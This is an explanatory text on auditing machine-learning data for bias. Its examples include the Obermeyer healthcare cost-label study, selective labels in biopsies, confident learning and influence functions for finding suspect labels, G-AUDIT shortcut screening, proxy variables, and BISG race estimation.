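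If the score measures need equally well for both races, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally sick on average. In symbols, with *H* for health and *R* for the risk score:

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White]

Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm failed this test. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

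To find the cause, the researchers repeated the comparison using costs instead of health, and found little difference between Black and White patients with the same score. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit that checked predictions only against costs, the training label, would have found almost nothing wrong.

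The disparity arose because the link between sickness and spending differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. They had fewer specialist visits and inpatient operations, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest obstacles such as transport and work, distrust of doctors, and unequal treatment by them. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of costs would underestimate how sick Black patients were. Ten times as many records would have made the cost forecast more precise but would not have corrected that underestimate.

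To see how the choice of label affected the results, they trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
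| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look reasonable by ordinary performance measures, yet the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. In a separate simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the original algorithm's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures how far the original ranking was from treating equally sick patients equally, judged with hindsight. The last model's 26.7% is a better guide to what a developer could achieve by changing the label, because a real model has to predict illness before it happens.

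Human review did little to correct the fault. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 26.9%.

The study probably understates the gap in health. Its count of chronic illnesses is also a stand-in, since an illness enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. If Black patients saw doctors less often, the count would miss some of their illnesses. A cost label is partly defensible, as Obermeyer and colleagues accept, because one aim of these programmes is to save money. It is best to decide what a system should predict before anyone designs it.

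### After the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result comes from stored data and doesn't measure any change in who received care.

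Within days of publication, New York regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose Optum business made the program, to stop using it or show that it had no problem (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). In their letter, quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the regulators called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". The company defended its product.

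Researchers have since used the case to test ways of finding a bad label earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called AEquity. The researchers train a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimate from its learning curve how many records it would need for each group. If it would need many more for "high-risk" patients in one group than in the other, the label may be selecting different kinds of people.

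The method identified the faulty label with only 1,024 patients, half of them Black. When total costs defined high risk, the two groups differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, which means one group would need about 39% more records than the other. With chronic illnesses as the label, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A developer could therefore compare several candidate labels using a small sample. But Gulamali and colleagues already knew which label was at fault. In a new case, a difference could arise because the groups have different illnesses, and labels that are wrong for both groups can be equally easy to learn for each.

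When the label is a stand-in for the true outcome, adding a feature, a recorded fact the model predicts from, can also make predictions of that outcome worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers often assume that an extra feature can only help, because a model will ignore it if it is useless. In the simplest case, let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the stand-in, *X* the features already in the model and *Z* the new one. If, among people with the same *X*, a higher *Z* is associated with a higher *Y′* but a lower *Y*, or the reverse, adding *Z* will make predictions of *Y* worse.

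Suppose people who live near hospitals seek care more readily for the same illness, but are no sicker in general. If two patients each cost $8,000 last year, and one lives beside a hospital and the other two hours away, the distant patient was probably sicker. A model that is trained on costs and uses distance will still predict higher costs next year for the nearby patient. Adding distance therefore improves the model's cost forecasts but worsens its ranking of patients by need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show the same problem when arrests are used to measure crime. They also show that more information generally does help when the errors in the label are independent random noise, so the danger comes specifically from systematic errors.

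### What a gap in label rates can prove

Obermeyer's group had health records to set against costs. Developers often have only the labels themselves, and many start by comparing how often each group gets the favourable one. ETSI recommends the disparate impact ratio:

disparate impact ratio = rate of favourable outcomes in the protected group / rate in the reference group

A value below 0.8 often counts as evidence of possible bias. ETSI applies the formula to a dataset of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census database, labelled by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The labels mark 6,662 of the 21,790 men (30.6%) and 1,179 of the 10,771 women (10.9%) as high earners, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.36.

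At least three different situations would produce that ratio of 0.36. The labels and the sample could both be right, with women in 1994 much less likely than men to earn that much. Or the survey could have reached high-earning women only half as often as other women, in which case the true share of women earning that much would be about 19.7%. Or the labels could be wrong for half of the high-earning women in the sample, which would make the true share 21.9%. The second situation calls for a better sample and the third for corrected labels. In the first, the data are accurate and the question is whether to use them.

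Women make up only a third of the records, possibly because of a sampling fault. Such a fault would change the share of women who earn more than $50,000 only if a woman's chance of being left out depended on her income.

ETSI also checked the labels and scored them at 100%. The check covered only the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000, less than half of one percent of the dataset. All of them should be labeled as high earners, and all were. The check could not have found low earners mislabeled as high earners, and it didn't separate men from women, so it doesn't show what caused the gap.

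Equal label rates across groups don't prove that a dataset is unbiased. Melanoma is less common in Black patients than in White patients, so a hospital's labels would be suspect if they marked the same share of both groups as having it. To find out why label rates differ between groups, developers have to compare the sample with an outside survey and the labels with an outside record, such as tax returns for income. If the sample and labels match these sources, the gap probably reflects a real difference between the groups.

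### When only some people get a true label

Sometimes the outside record exists only for people whom someone chose to test. This problem is called selective labels. The hospital learns biopsy results only for patients it biopsies, a bank learns who repays only among people it lends to, and customs officers learn what is in a suitcase only by searching it. If the decision to test, lend or search depends on a person's group, the labels will too.

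Suppose 1,000 patients with light skin and 1,000 with dark skin come to the clinic, and each group contains 50 cancers. The doctors do 300 biopsies on the first group and find 45 of the cancers. They do 100 on the second group and find 30. The hospital labels every untested mole harmless, so its records show cancer rates of 4.5% and 3.0%, although the true rate is 5% in both groups.

Suppose a model catches 90% of the recorded cancers in each group and none of the unrecorded ones, which were labelled harmless in its training data. The hospital's test data come from the same records, so the model appears to work equally well for both groups. But it catches 81% of all cancers in light skin and 54% in dark skin.

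Dropping the untested patients doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining patients with dark skin would mostly be those with obvious signs, and the model would learn little about subtle cancers in that group. We also can't tell from the records how many cancers are missing. Among the patients with dark skin, 30 have confirmed cancer and 900 were never tested, so the total could be anywhere from 30 to 930. If untested moles are no more likely to be cancerous than tested ones, the upper limit falls to 300, but that range is still too wide to use for planning.

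The proportion of tests that come back positive can suggest whether doctors apply the same standard to each group. In the example, 15% of biopsies on light skin and 30% of those on dark skin find cancer, which suggests that doctors wait for stronger signs before testing dark skin. But the proportions could also differ if doctors applied the same standard to both groups and one group's moles were more often clearly harmless or clearly dangerous.

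Better evidence requires true labels for some people who would normally not get them. The hospital could invite a random sample of untested patients back for an examination a year later, and a bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If patients see whichever doctor is free, the hospital can also compare doctors who order many biopsies with doctors who order few. The extra cancers found by the doctors who order many indicate how many the others miss.

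### Asking people to label again

When a person made the labels by eye, other people can label the same data again. The hospital would give its photographs to several dermatologists without showing them the original labels or each other's answers, since people tend to defer to an answer they have seen. The hospital can't hide the patient's skin tone, so some of the dermatologists should have long experience with dark skin. It would then calculate accuracy and mean bias for each group, using biopsy results wherever it has them.

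Fairly small samples can be enough to detect large differences. If 200 photographs per group were relabelled and the error rates were 10% and 20%, the difference would be ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. The hospital has only 300 photographs of dark skin, so it could relabel them all.

Developers can learn something from disagreement even when they don't know who is right. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, though, because two people agree often by chance when one answer is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

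κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors agree on 90% of photographs of light skin and 90% of photographs of dark skin. For light skin, each doctor answers "refer" half the time, so they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. For dark skin, each answers "refer" 10% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.44. The doctors' judgements about dark skin are therefore much less dependable than you would think from the 90% agreement.

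Phrases that are ordinary or friendly among speakers of a dialect can look rude to people who don't know it, so a panel of such annotators might well agree on a wrong label. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that widely used datasets for training hate-speech detectors were more likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Classifiers trained on these datasets marked tweets in that dialect as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. When Sap's team told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. So the hospital, or anyone else who buys labels, should record who the annotators were and compare their answers by the annotators' background as well as by the group being labelled.

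### Using a model to find suspect labels

Relabelling everything is expensive, so developers want software to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong. The usual method is confident learning, which looks for labels that differ from a model's high-confidence predictions.

To apply it, the hospital would split its training photographs into five parts, train a model on four and use it to predict the labels in the fifth, then repeat this until it had predictions for all five parts. It would then set a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the models gave that label across the photographs that carry it. If the threshold for "refer" is 0.70, a photograph labelled "do not refer" that scores 0.85 for "refer" is suspect. Finally, the hospital would count the suspect photographs in each group, separating those labelled "refer" from those labelled "do not refer".

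*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to segmentation, in which an annotator outlines an object, such as a mole, and the label is the set of pixels inside the outline. The audit treats each pixel as a separate label. For each image, it divides the number of suspect pixels by the number that the annotator, the model or both place inside the object, then averages the result over a group's images.

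Parikh and colleagues applied the method to 2,394 magnified skin images, each with outlines from two to five annotators. The suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin tones and 27.2% for darker ones, and the suspect outlines for darker skin tended to be too small. These rates measure disagreement between a model and the annotators, so they don't establish that annotators made twice as many mistakes on dark skin. The researchers caution that differences in image difficulty or drawing style may account for much of the gap. A mole's edge can be harder for both the model and a person to detect on dark skin. A hospital can still use the results to decide which outlines its experts should review first.

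The method is easier to judge when the researchers create the errors themselves. Parikh and colleagues took 30,000 face images and shrank the outlines in a chosen share of the women's pictures. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% with no outlines altered to 9.3% with a quarter altered and 15.0% with half altered, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. The audit identified the right group and detected that the outlines were too small. On microscope images of cells, where the altered outlines changed only about 4% of pixels, the suspected error rate barely changed.

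Another approach starts from a model's mistakes and traces them back to training examples. An influence function estimates how much the model's error on test example *k* would change if training example *j* counted slightly more:

influence of *j* on *k* ≈ −∇L(*k*) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*j*)

L is the error on one example. Its gradient, ∇L, describes how that error changes as each parameter changes, and H describes how sharply the overall training error curves around the finished model. A positive result means training example *j* increases the error on *k*. With this formula, developers don't have to retrain the model once for every example they want to check.

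Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tried this on handwritten fours and nines in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*. They relabelled a random 20% of the nines as fours, trained a model, and averaged each training example's influence over all the test digits the model got wrong. One threshold on that average flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones. By those figures, roughly 96% of the flagged examples were mislabelled, so an expert reviewing them would spend little time on correct labels.

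On chest X-rays, Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The false labels again tended to have higher influence scores. The calculation was rougher because they used only the network's last layer, since a full H is impractical for a network with 11 million parameters.

### Errors that a model learns

In both experiments, most of the affected group's labels were still correct, at least where the audits worked well. Four-fifths of the nines were still labeled as nines, so the model could learn what a nine looks like, and the ones mislabeled as fours stood out. Real label bias may not leave a correct majority. If the clinic's doctors have always judged early melanomas on dark soles to be harmless, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. Its predictions will match the labels, so confident learning won't flag the errors.

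Parikh and colleagues saw early signs of this. When they shrank the outlines in every picture of a woman, the labels were far worse than when they shrank the outlines in half of those pictures, but the signal that the outlines were too small was less than half as strong. The signal weakened because the model had learned to draw small outlines for women.

Ordinary test scores can fail in the same way, because developers usually test a model against labels from the same source. As alteration rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in performance between men and women grew from 5.5 to 17.0 percentage points when measured against the correct outlines, but shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 when measured against the altered ones. A team that had only the altered outlines would have mistakenly reported progress. Influence functions have this weakness too, since they start from a list of the model's mistakes, and that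 list would be wrong if the test set contained the clinic's errors.

A low count of suspect labels is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct, and the more consistent the bias, the weaker the evidence. To catch melanomas on the soles of dark-skinned patients' feet, the hospital needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own doctors' judgement, such as a regional cancer register. If the register shows that a dozen patients labelled "do not refer" had advanced melanoma two years later, and nine of them have dark skin, the hospital has found a fault that analysing its own labels probably wouldn't have revealed.

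## Could a model learn the wrong signal from the data?

Suppose the hospital now has photographs that match its patients and labels that later biopsies confirm. A model trained on them could still learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Clinicians often lay a small ruler beside a growth they want to track, presumably more often when the growth worries them. A ruler in the picture then predicts cancer, so the model can lower its training error by relying on rulers.

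In this dataset the ruler is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but is not relevant to the task. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin-cancer model that had learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with malignant lesions, and gave 40% more false positives on images with those markings. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, mentions X-ray models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert those drains to treat the condition, so such a model would do better on patients already in treatment than on undiagnosed ones. In another of its examples, the identity of the scanner predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly.

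### Why balanced counts don't rule out shortcuts

Imagine 2,000 photographs, divided like this:

| | Cancer, ruler | Cancer, no ruler | Harmless, ruler | Harmless, no ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Dark skin | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

The two groups are the same size and have the same number of cancers, and every label is correct. The rule "refer if there is a ruler" is right for 80% of each group, so comparing accuracy between groups doesn't reveal the problem either. On photographs that family doctors take with their phones, where nobody uses a ruler, the same rule refers no one. A real model would probably combine the ruler with the look of the mole, so its performance would drop less. But the hospital's test photographs come from the same clinic and contain the same rulers, so its test score would not reveal the drop.

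Shortcuts can also hurt one group more than another. If the staff had used rulers for only 200 of the 500 cancers in dark skin, the rule would catch 80% of cancers in light skin and 40% in dark skin.

### How much an attribute reveals about the label

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed the G-AUDIT method (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing) to find possible shortcuts before anyone trains the final model. According to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), the work has appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. G-AUDIT extends an earlier method for medical images, which Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues tested on skin photographs in *Data AUDIT* (2023).

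An attribute is any recorded fact about an example other than its label, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a model could recover the attribute from the photograph. An attribute can act as a shortcut only if it has some utility and some detectability. For example, if someone crops a ruler out of every photograph, the ruler can't mislead a model, even if its presence was closely correlated with the diagnosis.

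Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible value and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. H(*Y* | *A*) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known.

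Half of the 2,000 photographs show cancer, so H(*Y*) = 1. Of the 1,000 with a ruler, 800 show cancer, which leaves an uncertainty of

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72

Of the 1,000 without a ruler, 200 show cancer, which also leaves 0.72. The ruler's utility is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

Mutual information falls quickly as the association weakens. If rulers appeared in 60% of the cancers and 40% of the harmless moles, the utility would be only 0.03, although rulers could still improve a model's predictions. The utility would be zero if rulers were equally common in both.

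Raw mutual information favours attributes with many values. Take the photograph's file number. Each number occurs once, so knowing it settles the label, and its utility is a full bit, even though it would be useless for a new photograph. G-AUDIT therefore adjusts for chance. The usual form of the adjustment is

adjusted score = (MI − E) / (M − E)

where E is the mutual information to expect if the attribute's values were shuffled at random among the photographs, and M is a ceiling worked out from the two entropies. Shuffled file numbers also settle every label, so E equals MI and the file number scores zero. For the ruler, E is almost nothing and M is 1, so the score stays at 0.28.

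### Whether a model could see it

To measure detectability, the hospital would train a network to predict the attribute from the photograph alone. The network has to make its predictions on photographs it hasn't trained on, because it could have memorised the answers for the others. The hospital would therefore use cross-validation, rotating the training and held-out parts as it did to find suspect labels. Detectability is the mutual information between the true and predicted attributes, again adjusted for chance.

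When the label causes what the data show, as cancer causes the look of a mole, an attribute can seem visible in the data only because it is correlated with the label. Suppose the hospital's database records which patients agreed to take part in research, and 80% of those with cancer agreed, compared with 20% of the rest. A network that recognises cancer perfectly could then guess consent correctly 80% of the time, even though nothing in a photograph shows consent.

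Pavlak and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They invented an "invisible artifact", a tag that followed the diagnosis to varying degrees but changed nothing in the images. When the tag followed the diagnosis closely enough, networks predicted it well above chance. The solution is to condition on the label, which means asking how well the network predicts the attribute among photographs that share a diagnosis:

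CMI(*Â*; *A* | *Y*) = H(*Â* | *Y*) − H(*Â* | *A*, *Y*)

Here *Â* is the predicted attribute. With this measure, the invisible tag's detectability was indistinguishable from zero. G-AUDIT conditions on the label by training a separate network for each label value. The hospital should also score the predictions separately within each label. Otherwise one network could predict "consented" for every cancer and the other "refused" for every harmless mole, and pooling their predictions would reintroduce the association between consent and diagnosis.

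When the data cause the label, conditioning on the label creates misleading associations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 intensive-care patients have severe wounds and 100 have a severe infection. The two conditions are unrelated, and ten patients have both. Everyone with either condition dies, and everyone else survives. Among the 190 who die, all 90 without wounds have the infection, compared with ten of the 100 with wounds. Wounds therefore strongly predict the absence of infection among the patients who die, though they don't predict it in the unit as a whole. For data like these, G-AUDIT measures detectability without conditioning on the label.

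Some of the hospital's labels record cancers that a biopsy confirmed. Those cancers were there before the photograph was taken and affected how it looked. Other labels come from a clinic doctor who judged an unclear case by eye, so they are based on the photograph. It would be safer to audit the two sets separately.

### What the audits found

Pavlak and colleagues first tested the method on shortcuts they had created. They altered skin images in various ways, such as heavy compression, and made the alteration more common among malignant lesions. They then tested the resulting models on a worst case in which every harmless lesion had the alteration and no malignant one did. As the alteration's utility rose, the models' performance soon fell below chance. A statistical test of detectability found 32 of the 36 combinations of alteration and strength. The four it missed all involved very light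 compression, which hardly affected the models. Among alterations with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage, which supports measuring both utility and detectability.

The researchers then screened the real attributes of HAM10000, a public collection of magnified skin images. They used the 7,387 images left after removing repeat pictures of the same lesion. The images came from two sites, and the site an image came from was the most worrying attribute, ahead of skin tone, rulers and ink markings.

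The later G-AUDIT study covered 25,331 skin-lesion images. The year of collection scored 0.052 for utility and 0.862 for detectability. Even a utility this low would correspond, in the hospital's balanced example, to rulers in about 63% of the cancers and 37% of the harmless moles. A mole doesn't show the year it was photographed, so a network that can recover the year is probably recognising the cameras and clinics that supplied the images at different times. The Jerusalem Post reports that image height, image width and year were the attributes with the highest risk. The researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions before training, so the original size must have left traces.

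Skin colour scored 0.000 for utility and 0.424 for detectability, so a network could partly detect it but would have gained nothing by using it to predict the diagnosis. Utility doesn't measure whether a dataset has enough images of dark skin, so a model trained on these images could still work less well on dark skin.

The G-AUDIT team tested how much attributes with such scores could harm a model's performance. They added an artificial mark that any network could see and varied how often it matched the diagnosis. They trained a model at each level, then tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For marks about as informative as the real attributes, the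 worst-case loss in AUC was about 0.2, which would lower a model's AUC from 0.90 to 0.70.

That figure is an approximate upper limit, because real attributes are harder to see than the artificial mark and a change of clinic seldom reverses an association completely. The loss should be smaller for the hospital's phone photographs, where rulers would be absent rather than appear beside harmless moles.

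The team also audited text models that detect stigmatising language in medical notes. Each example is a word such as "claims" with the ten words on either side, and annotators decided whether the writer was casting doubt on the patient or, say, discussing an insurance claim. The team screened the patient's race and sex and the department that wrote the note. For several of the tasks, The Jerusalem Post reports, the department was a greater risk than race or sex. Checking only legally protected traits would have missed this risk. A model could learn how a department writes and then mark a surgeon's note as stigmatising because surgeons' notes in the training data often were.

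The third audit covered tables of intensive-care records, with death as the label. The attributes included ethnicity, type of insurance, treatments such as ventilation, and whether a measurement was missing. A missing measurement can be informative because staff order tests for a reason. If nobody tested a patient's potassium, perhaps nobody was worried, and a model could learn "no potassium result" as a sign of survival. It would then fail in a unit that tests everyone. ICT Health reports that the audits of images, notes and tables revealed differences in how people had collected the data, and other circumstances unrelated to the patients' health.

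### Telling where a picture came from

The site was the top concern in HAM10000, and networks are very good at recognising where a picture came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) describe a test called "Name That Dataset". They took pictures from twelve collections that vision researchers used at the time and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection each came from. It did much better than chance. Even with only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

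When Liu and He repeated the game with three much larger web collections, their network reached the 84.7% mentioned earlier. They also asked 20 machine-learning researchers to play, letting them browse as many labelled examples as they wanted. The researchers averaged 45.4%, while a tiny network with 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. The network evidently used cues that people overlook.

Some of these cues come from image size, as Saleknia and Sabokrou showed with their meaningless textures. In another test, they shrank every picture to 112 pixels across and enlarged it again, which blurs the traces of earlier resizing. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Shrinking also destroys real detail, so the loss of those traces may not account for the whole drop.

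The collections also differ in content. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the same three collections and trained a new classifier each time. Guessing which collection an image came from would be right a third of the time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original pictures | 82.0% |
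| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| The picture's average colour | 48.5% |

Captions contain no pixels, so marks left by resizing images can hardly explain the 63.8%. The YFCC collection has more outdoor scenes with people, and the DataComp collection has many digital graphics.

Zeng and colleagues also trained an image generator on each collection. The classifier matched the generated pictures to the right collection 77.6% of the time. Developers who generate new examples from a dataset to escape its quirks may therefore reproduce those quirks.

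Recognising a photograph's source becomes a shortcut only when the sources have different proportions of each label. A hospital can create this problem by combining sources to improve its coverage. Suppose it combines 5,000 photographs from the skin clinic, 2,000 of them cancers, with 5,000 from family doctors, 250 of them cancers. A model that used only the source, scoring every clinic photograph higher, would have an AUC of 0.75 on the combined set. Among the family doctors' photographs, which are the ones that matter, its AUC would be 0.5. The hospital should therefore report results for each source separately. It could also select training photographs so that cancers make up the same share of each source, though the model's risk estimates would then need correcting for the true rate of cancer.

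Adding sources is still worthwhile. When Liu and He trained models on each of six collections and tested them on all six, every model did best on its own collection. A model trained on an equal mixture, with no more images in total, had the lowest average error.

### Why deleting the sensitive column doesn't remove the information

Deleting race or sex from the data, as people often propose, usually doesn't stop a model from using that information. If the other columns can predict the deleted one, the data still contains the information. A column that allows such a prediction is called a proxy.

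Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The north of the city is home to 450 applicants from group A and 50 from group B, and the south to 50 from group A and 450 from group B. Loan officers approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B in both districts, although the two groups were equally likely to repay. The bank deletes the group column and trains a model to predict approval from district.

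In the north, officers approved 360 people from group A and 20 from group B, which is 380 of 500, or 76%. In the south, they approved 40 and 180, which is 220 of 500, or 44%. The model learns these rates as its scores. Since 90% of group A live in the north, the group's average score is 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 44 = 72.8%. Group B's average is 47.2%. Deleting the column has reduced the gap from 40 percentage points to about 26, so the model will still pass on most of the old unfairness even though it isn't given anyone's group.

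District alone identifies an applicant's group correctly 90% of the time, and has 0.53 bits of mutual information with it, out of a maximum of 1. Even if the bank deletes district as well, several weaker proxies together can replace it. If three columns each identify the group correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote among them will be correct about 90% of the time. Checking columns one at a time isn't enough, so the bank should train a model to predict the group from all the remaining columns together and use its score to judge how much information about the group is left.

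Deleting every proxy may also remove information the bank has good reason to use. Income, for example, differs between groups in many places, but it also affects whether someone can repay a loan.

Photographs and scans have no column for race that could be deleted. As Pavlak and colleagues note, earlier research showed that networks can identify a patient's race from medical images in which nobody expected it to be visible. This doesn't prove that a diagnostic model uses race. The risk that it does is greatest where race also predicts the label, which is what utility measures.

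The bank would do better to keep the group column in its records, even if the model doesn't use it. Without that column, nobody could have calculated the 26-point gap. Researchers also use proxies deliberately to estimate group membership where nobody recorded it.

### What the screening can miss

An audit of this kind can only screen attributes that somebody recorded. ICT Health mentions a model that was supposed to tell a person's sex from photographs of their eyes but relied mainly on mascara, which few datasets record. Some attributes are easy to recover afterwards, such as the date and dimensions of an image file. The hospital's staff could also go through the photographs and mark the ones that show a ruler, but only if they thought to look for rulers.

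A cruder test needs no list. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from the top left corner of each picture in a face-recognition dataset and trained a network on those squares alone. The network didn't need a face to do far better than chance. The hospital could cover the mole in every photograph and train a model on what remains. If that model predicts cancer, the surroundings contain a signal, though it may be a legitimate one, since sun-damaged skin is a real warning sign.

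The audits also score attributes one at a time, so they can miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of attributes. For example, two clinics could have equal numbers of patients and equal cancer rates, but one might use rulers for all cancerous moles and no harmless ones, while the other does the reverse. Neither the clinic nor the ruler would have any utility alone, but together they would predict every label. A low detectability score may also mean only that the network was too weak to find the attribute.

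An attribute can score high on both measures without being a flaw. Melanoma becomes more common with age, so a model that uses signs of aged skin may be relying on sound medical evidence. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and lesion position out of their list of concerns for this reason. Ventilation in intensive care is harder to classify. Patients on ventilators are more likely to die because they are sicker, so ventilation is a fair sign of how ill someone is. But it also reflects how readily a unit ventilates its patients, and a model that learned one unit's habits could misjudge patients in another. A doctor who knows both units has to decide whether to keep the attribute.

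## How can groups be compared when nobody recorded group membership?

The bank that deleted its group column had to go back to it to measure the 26-point gap in its model's scores. Obermeyer's group likewise needed patients' race to find that patients of different races with the same score were not equally sick, although the algorithm never used race. Most organisations have no such data. Many never asked for it, and some are not allowed to. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) explain in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* that US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but also restricts them from asking applicants their race, with a few exceptions such as mortgages. Other organisations could ask but fear a leak, a lawsuit or offending customers.

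### Asking people

LinkedIn asks its US members for their race in a voluntary survey. About 6% have answered, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), and they differ from the members who haven't.

That difference can distort a comparison. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. In group A, 6% of applicants answer the survey, whether approved or refused. In group B, 12% of approved applicants answer, but only 4% of refused applicants do. Among those who answer, the approval rate is still 80% in group A, but it is 67% in group B (48 approved and 24 refused), so the 40-point gap looks like 13 points. LinkedIn tried to correct its figures for differences in who answers. The corrected figures showed which group was worse off, but the size of the gap was hard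 to estimate accurately, and each new system needed its own correction.

A small random sample is better than a large voluntary one, provided most people in it agree to answer. If the bank picked 400 applicants at random and about 200 came from each group, it could estimate the gap to within about nine percentage points. It could also recruit volunteers for a new dataset, as Sony did for FHIBE, a set of images of people who reported their own traits. Data from volunteers can show how a finished model treats people like them, but not whom the bank's old records left out.

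### Using someone else's records, or someone else's eyes

The bank could ask a body that already records group membership, such as a statistics office, to make the comparison. The bank would send its loan decisions with coded identifiers, and the office would match them to its own records and return only an approval rate for each group. People who have moved, or whose names have several spellings, are harder to match. If such people are more common in one group, the matched records will misrepresent that group.

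Airbnb similarly uses outside parties to measure differences in how often hosts accept bookings. Osoba and colleagues report that in its Project Lighthouse, a third party estimates demographics and an external partner does the computation. The project also makes the records less precise until each looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others, a safeguard called *k*-anonymity.

Annotators can guess group membership from photographs. The hospital, for example, could have dermatologists grade skin tone. But photographs don't show religion or most disabilities, and the race an annotator perceives may differ from the one the person would state. Perceived race is arguably the better measure when the suspected unfairness comes from someone looking at a face, such as a host looking at a guest's profile photo.

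Even random labelling mistakes shrink the measured gap between groups. If annotators mislabel one person in ten in each of two equal-sized groups, the bank's 40-point gap appears as 32 points, because a tenth of each labelled group belongs to the other. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, but the ban doesn't cover labelling lawfully acquired image sets (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

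### Estimating race from a name and an address

American regulators and researchers often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two kinds of census figures, the racial mix of people with a given surname and the places where each racial group lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

Here is the calculation for an invented applicant, with only three groups to keep it short:

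| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial mix of people with this surname | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| People living in this postcode, per 10,000 of the group nationally | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Product | 0.60 | 1.75 | 0.10 |
| Product divided by the total of 2.45 | 24% | 71% | 4% |

Judging by surname alone, the applicant is probably White. When the address is also considered, the applicant is more likely to be Black than White, because Black Americans are five times as likely as White Americans to live in this postcode.

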